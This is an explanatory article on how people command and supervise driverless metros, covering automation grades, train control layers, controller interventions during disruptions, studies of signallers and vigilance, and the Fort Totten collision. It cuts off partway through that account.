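# Human Command and Supervision of Autonomous Infrastructure

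## What does it mean to command a system that runs itself?

A driverless metro is an urban railway whose trains run without a driver and, in the most developed form, without any staff aboard. Computers drive the trains, keep them apart and operate the doors. People decide when and how often the trains run, watch the line from a control centre and take charge when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which people set goals and limits, monitor the system and step in when needed, while machines control it from moment to moment. Much other infrastructure works in a similar way, but the driverless metro shows the arrangement most plainly because nobody at the front of the train can make up for a mistake by the machines or the control centre.

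In Dubai, about 20 people per shift supervise the whole metro, even at rush hour. They watch pictures from 9,000 cameras on a wall of screens and are responsible for 129 trains and 53 stations. They add trains at busy times and run fewer when the crowds thin. Saseendran, in *Dubai Metro*, described the control room after a press tour in September 2025. Each agent looks after the trains and stations in one segment of the network, a separate group watches the depots and alarms, and duty managers oversee the day as a whole. There are more than six trains for each person on shift, and probably more for each agent on the line, since the 20 seem to include the depot staff and managers. The wider workforce in operations, maintenance and safety numbers 1,800. The metro carried about 850,000 passengers a day at the time of the tour and carries around a million now, according to Varghese, in *How big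 is Dubai's Gold Line against other driverless metros worldwide*.

### How far driverless metros have spread

The highest grade of railway automation, grade of automation 4 (GoA4), means that trains need no staff aboard. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP Dev, a subsidiary of the Paris metro operator, reports that the world's GoA4 network exceeds 2,300 km and should double by 2030. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from UITP, the international association of public transport, already gave a total of 2,279 km in 60 cities for the end of 2023. That was 11% of all metro length and 75% more than three years earlier. UITP has not replaced that count, and its *Latest Statistics* page still offers metro figures for the same 202 cities.

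Chinese figures show that both totals are now too low. In June 2026 China alone had 1,925 km of line running at GoA4, according to *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁* (毛 and 包, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua based on data from the national metro association. RATP Dev's map gives China 1,000 km. Replacing that with the Chinese figure brings the world total to roughly 3,300 km.

That sum is rough, because each body defines "metro" differently. 中国城市轨道交通协会, China's urban rail association, includes some suburban railways and small rubber-tyred systems in its yearly count, *2025 年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026), while UITP leaves suburban railways out. UITP has also published two totals for 2023. The lower one, 1,686 km, comes from a study with the consultants Roland Berger, summarised in Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*. All the counts show that automated metros are growing.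 Fully automatic lines made up 54% of the urban rail length that China opened in 2025. Worldwide, 73% of that year's new rapid transit lines with their own separate track were automated, according to *No Need to Wait* by the Effective Transit Alliance, a New York campaign group.

### The supervisor's work

The most widely used account of supervisory control comes from the American engineer Thomas Sheridan. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* (Sheridan, 2021) compares the person in charge of automation to a manager of human staff. The manager gives directives, and the staff turn them into detailed action and report back in summary. Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five successive roles: planning, teaching (instructing the machine), monitoring, intervening and learning.

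Each role has a counterpart in Dubai. Planners decide how many trains the morning peak needs. Staff then instruct the system by turning the plan into a timetable the computers can execute. The agents monitor their segments, and when a train or station fails, the agent for that segment intervenes, following a set procedure to restore service. Learning takes the longest. After floods in April 2024 closed stations on both lines, Dubai's transport authority rewrote its emergency plans and now tests them regularly.

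In a text for HFES, the professional society for human factors research, Sheridan listed six functions instead of five, with diagnosing as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. This step matters in a control centre because an alarm shows that something is wrong but often not what caused it, and a controller who has stopped a train still has to find the cause before letting it continue.

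In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) listed urban rapid transit as a supervisory control job, along with operating nuclear power plants, chemical plants, aircraft and ships. They pointed out that operators must take in large amounts of information quickly and that their decisions can have serious consequences. A metro controller may spend most of a shift watching trains run normally, but must be ready to work under these demands at any moment.

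### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Sheridan's roles describe what the supervisor does, while a second set of terms describes the supervisor's position in relation to the machine's decisions. These terms became common in Europe largely through non-binding guidelines published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission appointed. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page lists three approaches to oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command.

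The group defines a human in the loop as someone who can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which it says is often neither possible nor desirable. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. A human in command can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

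Engineers tend to define the first two more sharply. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. The group wrote for artificial intelligence, but the terms also fit systems that follow fixed rules, such as those that keep metro trains apart. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, and this principle also fits both kinds of system.

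One railway can use all three positions at once. On a metro with drivers and automatic driving, the driver is in the loop for departure, because the train waits for the driver to close the doors and start it. Between stations, the driver is on the loop, watching the computer accelerate and brake. The managers who decide whether the line runs in automatic mode are in command.

### Who acts when a door will not close

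The grades of automation record how these positions shift from people to machines. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines four grades, GoA1 to GoA4, and IEC (2025), the latest edition of its standard for urban train control, keeps that scale. Some tables add a GoA0 for driving by sight, as on a tram. The British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, says in its *Goal-setting Principles* for unattended trains that reliance on operations staff falls as the grade rises. For example, the grades differ in how a jammed door is handled.

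| Grade | Name in the standard | Who drives between stations | Who handles a door that will not close |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Non-automated | A driver, while automatic protection enforces speed and distance | The driver |
| GoA2 | Semi-automated | The system, with a driver in the cab | The driver |
| GoA3 | Driverless | The system, with an attendant aboard | The attendant |
| GoA4 | Unattended | The system, with nobody needed aboard | The system holds the train; the control centre sends staff |

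Suppose a bag strap catches in a train door. At GoA1 and GoA2, the driver sees that the door has not closed, opens it, tries again and, if that fails, walks back to look. Warsaw's two metro lines run at GoA2. The driver there still closes the doors and can step in when something goes wrong, according to Anna Bartoń of the city's metro company in Rzeczpospolita's *Autonomiczne metro w stolicy dopiero na linii M4*. At GoA3, the cab is empty, and an attendant elsewhere on the train works the doors and can drive in an emergency, according to Wikipedia's *List of driverless train systems*.

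At GoA4 the system monitors passengers getting on and off and starts the train. If a sensor does not confirm that a door has shut, the train stays at the platform. The system typically reopens the door and tries again, then raises an alarm in the control centre. An agent there checks the camera, speaks to the passengers and sends someone from the station to free the door or lock it out of use. This takes longer than the half minute a driver would need, and the trains behind begin to queue.

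That sequence does not always hold. In April 2025 a peak-hour train on Sydney's driverless M1 line travelled with a door open while staff stood guard in front of it. A sign above the door marked it as out of service, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Sydney Metro M1 line passengers left hanging on as door stays open* (2025). The state transport minister, John Graham, said he had been advised that staff had overridden the door by hand and that this was the wrong procedure. The train ran like that for two minutes, according to Railway Supply's *Sydney Metro safety faces scrutiny after open door incident*, although the line has safeguards designed to stop a train with open doors. The staff had the authority to override a protection and used it at the wrong moment. The operator then tightened its rules on manual overrides.

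### Safe state and operating envelope

Holding a train at the platform works because a stationary train is harmless in most circumstances. Engineers call a condition that a system can fall back to without causing harm a safe state, and driverless operation depends on having one. Ponsard, Massonet and Dallons, who compared automation in cars, railways and aircraft, described the difficulty for a car that can drive itself only in some situations. When it meets a situation it cannot handle, it has to return control to a driver who may no longer be paying attention. A GoA4 train has no driver to return control to, so it stops.

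Stopping a train between stations keeps it from hitting anything but can leave its passengers shut in a tunnel, perhaps in heat or smoke. IEC (2009), the safety standard for driverless metros, therefore includes operating rules for rescuing passengers, for fire and for removing stranded trains. The standard's table of basic functions, which the Office of Rail and Road reproduces in its guidance, lets the system, control-centre staff or both handle emergencies at GoA4.

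Automation also has an operating envelope, the situations engineers designed it for and authorities approved it for. Dubai's metro went outside ordinary conditions in April 2024, when the heaviest rain in 75 years flooded the city. Hassan Al Mutawa, the transport authority's director of rail operations, told Saseendran that nothing like it had happened there before. The metro's 99.7% punctuality figure is good evidence of how it performs inside its envelope but weak evidence of how it performs in a flood, because one bad week hardly changes an average over millions of journeys.

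### Three powers behind "ultimate control"

Someone who promises that people keep ultimate control of a system that runs itself may mean any of three powers. Different people hold these powers, and they work at different speeds.

The controllers on shift have the power to stop the system. They can hold one train or halt a whole line within seconds. On a metro this power is strong, because stopping usually leads to a safe state. But it is also narrow, because a person who can only stop the trains cannot decide where they go or how closely they follow one another, and can act only after noticing that something is wrong.

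Planners, engineers and safety authorities share the power to set the plan and the limits in advance. This power covers the timetable, the speed limits, the shortest permitted headway (the time between one train and the next) and the rule that a train with an open door stays where it is. The controller at the desk has only part of it, and can add trains at the peak but cannot rewrite the software that keeps trains apart. The great advantage of this power is that a limit applies to all 129 of Dubai's trains at once, including those that nobody is watching.

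The most far-reaching power is to withdraw the system from use. Controllers can take a single faulty train out of service, but only the operator's management, the transport authority or the regulator can close a line or end automatic running on it. The expert group was referring to this power when it defined a human in command as someone who can decide not to use the system. The power tends to weaken as a city comes to depend on the line. GoA4 trains often keep manual controls for computer failures, as the encyclopedia article *Grade of Automation* notes, but a metro that has never employed drivers cannot quickly find enough of them to run a full timetable. Without its automatic metro, Dubai would have to find other transport for a million people a day.

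*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the oversight of AI into real-time oversight, which halts or overrides single actions, systemic oversight, which redesigns or recalibrates the system, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. The match with the three powers is close but not exact, since a compliance officer may order a change to the system and leave it in service.

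Their warning applies to all three powers. They argue that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to see that action is necessary and enough influence over the system to carry it out. A metro controller who has a working stop command but does not know what is happening in the tunnel lacks that understanding.

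## How do people set a driverless metro's routes and timetable?

The planners' timetable and every change a controller makes to it reach the trains through several layers of equipment, some of which can reject an order.

### Which layer has the last word

The names of the layers go back at least half a century. *Automatic Train Control*, part of a 1976 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, separates train protection (preventing collisions and derailments), train operation (moving the train and stopping it at stations) and train supervision (directing trains in relation to the schedule). Supervision directs train operation within the limits set by protection, which overrides both.

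On a driverless metro, equipment supervises, drives and protects the trains. Automatic train supervision runs the timetable, requests routes and shows controllers the state of the line. Automatic train operation drives the trains. Automatic train protection enforces speed limits and the distance between trains. *Digital Train Control* (Erskine and Milburn, 2019) describes it as a fail-safe system that intervenes when a train exceeds its limits. Protection also includes the interlocking, which blocks any route that would conflict with another, though it is often a separate computer beside the track.

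Safety depends little on the driving software. The European Union Agency for Railways, in its *ATO operational requirements* (2024) for main lines, classifies automatic train operation as not safety-critical and assigns any safety requirement to other systems, such as train protection. If the software accelerates too hard towards a train ahead, the protection system applies the brakes. A fault in the driving software should therefore cause only a delay or a badly placed stop, and a collision would also require a fault in the protection system.

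Through the supervision system, controllers have wide power over what trains should do but almost none over what the protection system permits. In the talk *Railway automation*, Young (2019), an inspector at Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, calls automation "hard" when the machine has ultimate authority and "soft" when the human does. Young finds hard automation generally acceptable for protection systems that work in the background, and advises soft automation for systems that take over control. Driverless metros mostly follow that advice, since their interlocking and train protection are hard and their supervision system is soft. Automatic train operation is less easy to classify. Nobody aboard can overrule it, and a controller who dislikes how it drives can only hold or stop the train, lower its speed limit or send someone to drive it by hand.

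### One train's trip

Suppose a train is due to leave the first station of a line at 6:10 on a Monday. Planners wrote the timetable weeks earlier. The controllers select the weekday version, or another if there is a holiday or a football match, and the supervision system starts to carry it out. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), the part of the metro control standard that lists the system's functions, includes importing timetables, selecting one and modifying it during operation.

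Shortly before six, the supervision system assigns a parked train to the 6:10 run and switches it on. The train tests itself before it leaves the depot. Anonymous study notes for metro staff on Knowt, a website where students share notes, list the brakes, cab signalling, radio, cameras and lights among the items tested. The notes are a weak source, but the list is plausible for a train with nobody aboard. If the train fails the test, it stays in the depot and another takes the run.

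The supervision system now sends the interlocking a request for a route from the depot to the platform. According to *Who drives the driverless train?* by Alstom, which makes such systems, the interlocking first checks that no other train has the route. It then moves the points, the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another, and clears the train to go once it has confirmed everything.

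Under Metro Trains Sydney's *Communications Based Train Control (CBTC) systems* (2025), an operating rule for the city's driverless line, a signal can show "proceed" only when the track beyond it is empty, no conflicting route is set, and the points are in the correct position. Where computers space trains by their exact positions, the track need not be empty, but the trains must be far enough apart. If any condition is not met, the controller's route request stays pending. The controller can repeat the request or ask for a different path, but has no ordinary command to force the interlocking to grant it.

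Once the interlocking has granted the route, it locks the points so that neither the supervision system nor a controller can move them under a train. If someone cancels the route when a train is already close, the interlocking typically withdraws the train's permission to proceed at once but keeps the points locked until the train has had time to stop.

The train receives its authority to proceed as a target speed. In Sydney, the equipment uses each train's reported speed and location to set a safe zone around it, an arrangement called moving block. A following train can then close up to a safe braking distance instead of waiting for a whole fixed section of track to clear. The driving software decides when to accelerate and brake within the permitted speed, and it lines the train up with the platform doors.

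As a train moves along its route, axle counters at the edges of each track section count the wheels entering and leaving. When the two counts match, the section is empty, and the interlocking can release it and any points in it for the next route. Most modern systems release the route section by section, so a second train can cross the junction while the first is still on a later part of its route.

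Many older lines detect trains with a track circuit, a small electric current that runs through the rails. A train's wheels short-circuit it, and a relay beside the track drops. As *Automatic Train Control* explains, a broken rail or a dead battery also makes the relay drop, so the system treats these faults as a train and stops traffic. Other faults can hide a train. At Fort Totten in Washington in 2009, the equipment failed to detect a stationary train and another ran into it. The computers' verification procedures depend on accurate information about where the trains are, so they cannot ensure that there are no accidents, although Alstom says they do.

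Alstom also describes a newer design in which the control centre sends the destination straight to the train, and the train commands the points itself without going through the interlocking. This takes fewer exchanges between systems, so trains turn around faster at the end of the line. Other computers then have to check for conflicting movements and refuse them, and the controller's role stays the same.

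### Keeping the gaps even

Passengers do not check the timetable when a train comes every two minutes, and some automated metros hardly have one. Erskine and Milburn describe the usual automatic metro as running to a headway (a set interval between trains) instead of a timetable, with a uniform stopping pattern. Much of the supervision system's work is therefore to keep the trains evenly spaced, which engineers call regulation.

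Uneven spacing costs passengers time even when the number of trains stays the same. Nigel Wilson (2006), in *Real-Time Control Strategies for Rail Transit*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the formula for passengers who arrive at random:

average wait = (H ÷ 2) × (1 + c²)

Here H is the average headway and c is the standard deviation of the headways divided by H. With a train exactly every two minutes, c is zero and the average wait is one minute. If the gaps alternate between one minute and three, there are just as many trains, but c is 0.5. The average wait rises to 75 seconds because three out of four passengers now arrive during a long gap.

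Even spacing also tends to break down by itself. A train that runs slightly late finds more people on the platform, takes longer to load them and falls further behind. The train after it finds fewer people and catches up. For deviations of a few minutes, Wilson lists small corrections: changing a train's speed, changing how long it stops at the platform and using the spare time at the terminus. On a driverless line, the supervision system can make these corrections without human approval. Blockages of 5 to 30 minutes need larger changes. For those longer than half an hour, Wilson's remedies are running both directions over one track and replacing trains with buses. Controllers usually choose between these measures.

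### What a controller can order

In *A framework for evaluating operations control on a metro line*, Carrel, Mishalani and colleagues (2013) studied service control on the London Underground and listed ten kinds of change that controllers make to trains, including holding, diverting and withdrawing them. They also listed changes to crews, such as swapping drivers. A driverless line needs no crew changes, so a controller who wants an extra train at short notice does not have to find a driver.

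The table gives seven common commands. Details differ between lines.

| Command | Effect | What the equipment may refuse | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keeps a train at a platform past its departure time | Nothing | Nobody |
| Skip a stop | Runs the train through a station | An order that arrives when the train is already stopping | Usually nobody |
| Turn back early | Reverses a train before the terminus | A route over the crossover that another train occupies or has reserved | Usually nobody |
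| Add a train | Brings a spare train into service | A route out of the depot, or a train that fails its tests | Depot staff, on some lines |
| Set a route by hand | Replaces the path that the supervision system would choose | Any conflicting route | Usually nobody |
| Close a section | Keeps trains out of a stretch of track | Nothing when closing | Before reopening, whoever protects staff on the track |
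| Impose a speed limit | Lowers the highest speed that protection permits | Any attempt to exceed the built-in limit | Engineers, if the limit concerns the track |

Commands that hold or slow a train are rarely blocked, because a train that waits or slows down is seldom in danger. Commands that let a train move all have to pass the interlocking and the protection system. The equipment checks only whether an order is safe, not whether it is sensible. A tired controller who orders the wrong route will therefore usually cause a delay at worst, and one who orders an unnecessary hold will certainly cause one.

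Traffic controllers cannot lift every speed restriction. At Metro Trains Sydney, they apply and remove speed limits set for operational reasons, but only an engineering controller may apply, alter or remove a limit set for engineering reasons, such as a track defect. The engineering controller needs the authority of a maintenance representative, who also decides when trains may return to normal speed. This gives the decision to people who are not under pressure to make up time, as traffic controllers are when trains run late.

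Sydney also restricts when control of a station's tracks can pass from the control centre to a workstation at the station. The traffic controller responsible at the time must authorise the handover, and when staff have permission to work on the track there, the officer protecting them must also agree. Nobody may hand over control while a train is closely approaching the station.

All seven commands leave train protection working. An override in the strict sense replaces or suspends what the automation would do, and the most serious overrides set aside a safety check. The Sydney rule allows staff driving by hand to pass a signal at stop only under a separate procedure with its own form of authorisation. If they are not yet at a signal, the traffic controller must authorise them by voice to move up to it. People are then doing the interlocking's work by voice, which carries the risks of driving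 by hand after a failure. The open door on the same line in April 2025 was a smaller case, in which staff used an override that worked on the equipment but was not allowed by the procedure.

### Ten minutes on a blocked track

The commands that keep a service going are easiest to compare on an imaginary line. A round trip takes 60 minutes, including turning round at each end, and trains run every 2 minutes, so the line needs 60 ÷ 2 = 30 trains, 15 in each direction. A train breaks down at a platform halfway along the eastbound track and stands there for 10 minutes. Trains must run at least 90 seconds apart, and the controllers know at once how long the repair will take.

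If controllers do nothing, the gap in front of the stranded train grows from 2 minutes to 12. Four trains queue behind it, and a fifth arrives just as the fault clears. The queue then leaves at 90-second intervals. Each train is half a minute less late than the one in front, so the 10-minute delay takes 20 trains to disappear. Those trains, two thirds of the fleet, run too close together.

The controllers spread the long gap by holding the four trains ahead of the blockage at later stations. They hold the nearest train for 8 minutes and the next three for 6, 4 and 2 minutes. The 12-minute gap and the four ordinary gaps in front of it become five gaps of 4 minutes. The queue behind the blockage is as long as before, and passengers on the held trains lose up to 8 minutes.

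Turning trains back early fills the gap with trains from the other direction. Coor (1996), in *Analysis of the Short-Turning Strategy on High-Frequency Transit Lines*, defines this as taking a train out of service short of its destination and returning it to service in the opposite direction. Here, two westbound trains stop at the station just beyond the blockage, cross to the eastbound track and head east, dividing the 12 minutes into three gaps of 4. Their passengers must get off and wait 2 minutes for the next westbound train, and each missing train leaves a 4-minute gap on the rest of the westbound track. When those gaps reach the blocked station half an hour later, the late trains have closed one of them, but the other remains.

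| Response | Longest gap | Gaps of 4 minutes or more | Trains following at 90 seconds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 2 min | 0 | 0 | 1.0 min |
| Do nothing | 12 min | 1 | 20 | 1.9 min |
| Hold four trains ahead | 4 min | 5 | 20 | 1.2 min |
| Turn two trains back | 4 min | 4 | 16 | 1.2 min |

The figures describe the whole circuit once the queue has cleared. The 30 gaps always add up to 60 minutes, so a controller can spread a long gap across the others but cannot remove it. The figures for the two remedies are almost equal, so the choice depends on whether it is worse to keep four trainloads of people waiting on board or to make two trainloads transfer, and on how sure the controllers are about the 10 minutes.

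The estimate of how long the blockage will last matters more for turning trains back than for holding them. If the broken-down train recovers after 4 minutes, the controllers can release the held trains early and little is lost, but trains that have already turned back cannot undo it. The first of them may still be useful, but the second joins a queue, and westbound passengers have lost two trains for little benefit. Shen's 2000 thesis, *Integrated real-time disruption recovery strategies*, which modelled Boston's Red Line, likewise found that holding was fairly robust to a wrong estimate, while the benefit of turning back was quite sensitive to it.

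Wilson presented results from a model of the same line, with a train every 3.4 minutes on its central part. During a 10-minute blockage, holding trains saved 15% of total passenger waiting time, while combining holding with turning trains back saved only 8%. During a 20-minute blockage, both saved 43%. Turning back is worthwhile when the blockage is long compared with the time the manoeuvre takes. Controlling the trains behind the blockage saved almost no waiting time in either case. Holding trains ahead of the blockage at only one station saved nearly as much as holding them at several, which helps a controller who has little time to plan.

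Skipping a stop helps less than holding the train in front. In a small example from Wilson, trains run every 6 minutes and a 10-minute blockage leaves a gap of 16 minutes. Holding the train in front for 4 minutes cuts the gap to 12. Sending the delayed train past one station without stopping saves only one minute, and the people waiting there can't board it.

All of these percentages compare a good plan with no action. Carrel and colleagues object that controllers seldom do nothing, so the useful comparison is with what they already do. That is harder to measure because controllers work largely from experience and rules of thumb, and often learn their techniques by word of mouth. Venancio Marques Serra (2016), in *Disruption management on high frequency lines*, also found that they rely mainly on experience, judgment and intuition. The models show that the right intervention can help a great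 deal, but not how often controllers already choose it. They also assume that the length of the blockage is known, but in a real control room this is often the main unknown.

### Working beside an automatic route setter

On an ordinary day, the supervision system requests nearly all the routes itself. Main-line railways use similar equipment, and signallers, the staff who set routes from a signalling centre, work alongside it for whole shifts. Britain's version, Automatic Route Setting (ARS), dates from the late 1980s. It reads the timetable, sets a route for each arriving train and decides which goes first when two late trains need the same junction.

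In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested how automating route setting affects signallers. Six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, ran the same half hour of traffic three times on a training simulator. In one run they set every route by hand. In another they could use automatic routes, which send every train down the same fixed path until the signaller cancels them. In the other, ARS set the routes. The order of the runs varied between signallers. After 15 minutes of normal running, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station was closed, and the signaller had to route trains around it.

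The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes. The simulator scored each run by comparing it with the timetable.

| Automation | Average score | Workload before the closure | Workload after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes by hand | 75% | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Fixed automatic routes | 82% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| ARS | 85% | 1.8 | 3.7 |

ARS produced the highest average score and the most consistent scores, but most of the gain came from moving from manual work to fixed routes. The difference between fixed routes and ARS was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers did better with fixed routes. A metro line on which almost every train takes the same path is closer to the fixed-route case, so it may gain less from elaborate route-setting software than a main line with many junctions.

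Workload roughly doubled under ARS when the platform closed, a steeper rise than at the other two levels of automation. Balfe and colleagues connect this with "clumsy automation", which helps most when there is little to do and least when there is a lot. The term only partly fits their results, because the signallers still found the disrupted period easier with ARS than without it. ARS kept setting routes in the parts of the area that the closure did not affect. The strain came from the sudden change, when signallers who had been watching had to work out where everything was and start directing trains.

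The experiment was small and its disruption mild. Signallers dealt with one platform closure lasting 15 minutes, with hardly any of the phone calls that accompany a real incident. The simulator gave one score for each whole run, so the results don't show whether ARS kept its lead after the closure. The scores also measure punctuality rather than safety, as the interlocking was working at all three levels. The study's strength is that it tested experienced staff on equipment they knew, whereas much other research relies on students and invented tasks.

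Signallers controlled ARS with reminders, which are electronic blocks that a signaller places on a signal or a piece of track to stop anyone setting a route there. Reminders are meant for safety, but signallers used them much more with ARS than at the other two levels, because blocking its options was an easy way to make it choose the route they wanted. Balfe (2010), in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, the doctoral thesis behind much of this work, concluded that signallers had limited means of directing ARS and that poor feedback made it hard to understand and predict.

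ARS does not show which route it is about to set, so a signaller who suspects a bad choice has to guess, then either act first or leave it alone. To see how people handle this, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson watched 21 signallers in four signalling centres for 90 minutes at a time and gave them a questionnaire about their trust in ARS (*Understanding Is Key*, 2018). The observations took place at the same time of day, so people at the same desk faced nearly the same traffic, yet they behaved very differently. The share of time signallers spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%.

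Signallers who intervened often were more likely to agree that ARS was very unpredictable. Those who intervened little were more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups had similar opinions of its competence. Everyone agreed that ARS did well in normal running, and most thought it did poorly during disruption. For equipment that seldom breaks down, trust seems to depend more on whether people can follow what it is doing than on how competent they think it is.

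This result is tentative because the comparison used 19 signallers, with only 8 in the group that intervened least and 5 in the group that intervened most. The researchers tested 19 statements against three kinds of behaviour and found nine significant results, when about three could be expected by chance. Distrust may make people intervene, but people who intervene a lot may also see more of the equipment's mistakes and come to distrust it.

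Signallers use ARS even when they cannot predict what it will do next, and only one in the field study chose to work without it. *Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control* (2011), by Balfe and three colleagues, reports interviews with ten users who generally understood ARS poorly and could do little to predict it, but mostly coped successfully. People in the field study rated their own understanding more highly, although they were least sure why ARS made its decisions.

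For a metro control room, the simplest lesson is to display the supervision system's next few decisions before it carries them out, so that a controller can object in time. Better understanding may also have a drawback. In the field study, the signallers who spent the most time on things other than signalling were more likely to find ARS easy to understand, and more likely to assume it was right when they were unsure about one of its decisions. Balfe and colleagues see a possible risk of complacency, because a signaller who is content to leave ARS alone may be looking elsewhere when it makes a mistake.

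## How well can people watch a system that rarely fails?

A controller on a driverless metro may go a whole shift without seeing anything that needs a response. People find it difficult to watch for something that rarely happens, and psychologists have studied why since the 1940s.

Vigilance, the ability to keep one's attention on a task, declines quickly. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed signals late in their watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he asked people to watch a pointer that moved one step every second for two hours, and to report each time it jumped two steps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and their performance did not recover after that.

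Complacency means checking automation too little because it has worked well so far, and attending to something else instead. It can affect people who are alert and busy.

People who only monitor can also lose situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Someone who drives a train by hand gets much of this from the driving itself, while a controller has to build it from displays. When the automation fails, the controller may first have to work out where everything is, as the British signallers did when a platform closed during a simulator run. Engineers call this being "out of the loop". Losing manual skill is a separate problem, which appears when people have to take over.

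### Experiments on monitoring

The best-known experiment on complacency is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. They had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

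In one experiment, participants monitored an automated routine for handling malfunctions while they did other work. For some, the routine dealt with a constant 87.5% or about 56% of the malfunctions. For others, it switched between the two levels every 10 minutes. Participants with the constant routine caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, against about 82% for those whose routine kept changing. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the missed malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, so they could see the failures but stopped looking for them when they had other work.

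A metro controller nearly always has other work, such as radio calls, passenger announcements and late trains. The finding about constant reliability is also awkward for engineers, who try to build equipment that performs the same way every day. In one respect, a metro is a harder case than the simulator, because a controller may work for years without seeing the train protection system fail. In the simulator, even the better routine missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, so participants had regular practice at catching them.

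In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch should look less often at the one that rarely fails, so even someone who divides their attention sensibly will sometimes miss a failure. If they are right, telling controllers to try harder will not help much.

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments to see what happens as automation takes over more of a task (*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, 2014). Routine performance clearly improved and workload fell somewhat, but situation awareness got worse, and so did performance when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation went from helping people analyse information to selecting actions. A driverless metro is well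 past that point, because its supervision system chooses routes and adjusts train times by itself.

This pattern may not be general. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested professional operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator and did not find the trade-off, as they report in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Crews who know their plant well may cope with failures better than laboratory volunteers. But operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how they would watch the same screens on an uneventful night shift.

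### Main-line drivers and traffic controllers

European railways are preparing to introduce automatic driving on main lines with a driver still in the cab (GoA2). Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, studied how this would affect drivers and the staff who control traffic. The evidence on drivers is of a very different kind from the evidence on traffic staff.

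The researchers reviewed earlier studies of drivers and analysed the tasks of crews on Sweden's Iron Ore Line, who drive by hand today. They expect automatic driving to leave drivers with too little to do for long periods, leading to fatigue, falling vigilance and slower reactions to faults. They did not measure these risks and say they still need validation. They cite a simulator study by the Dutch train company NS, which suggests that companies may have to restrict automatic driving to set periods to keep drivers involved in the driving.

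A traffic control experiment in Utrecht involved 7 train drivers, 13 traffic controllers (who set routes and deal with incidents) and 6 network controllers (who replan or cancel trains across a larger area). Each team worked through a simulated service around Schiphol Airport, first with ordinary trains and then with automatic ones. One scenario had several late trains, and another had a police operation at a station and a broken set of points. After each run, participants rated their workload from 1 to 7.

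| Average workload rating | Late trains, driven by hand | Late trains, automatic | Disruption, driven by hand | Disruption, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The drivers' workload hardly changed, but both groups of controllers had a higher workload. The increase was statistically significant for the late trains but not for the disruption. Automatic trains follow the planned times to the second, so someone has to enter a new plan when a train is late. Traffic controllers had previously handled many delays locally, without changing the plan. The new arrangement moved this work to network controllers and, because the planning software did not suit it, added steps for everyone. The British route-setting software reduced workload because it took over work that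 signallers had been doing.

The teams always did the automatic runs second, and said the scenarios were easier by then because they knew them. This familiarity should have lowered the ratings, so the true increase may be larger, although tiredness at the end of the day may have raised them. Not everyone gave a rating after every run. Controllers felt busier, but it is unclear whether they missed more, because the researchers could not simulate a serious incident and did not measure performance.

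Average trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on a five-point scale over the day. Some drivers also wanted the cab display to show when the system was about to brake. The British signallers lacked the same kind of information about upcoming decisions.

### A train that disappeared at Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Washington metro train ran into the back of another near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. Each train had an operator in the cab, and the rear train was driving automatically. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traced the accident to a single track circuit covering 738 feet (225 metres) of line.

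A track circuit detects a train because the wheels short-circuit its signal. In this circuit, the electronic modules had begun to produce a stray signal that resembled the real one. The receiver picked up the stray signal, so the equipment treated the section as empty even with a train standing on it.

Five days before the collision, a crew replaced a circuit part that sits between the rails. Afterwards the circuit kept switching between occupied and empty when no train was there, a fault technicians called "bobbing". The crew watched two trains pass and saw no problem with detection, although the recorded data show that the circuit missed the first of them. They told the maintenance desk that the circuit was still bobbing and went off duty. The desk opened a work order, but nobody acted on it. The authority gave priority to faults that affected train movements, and trains were still getting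 through.

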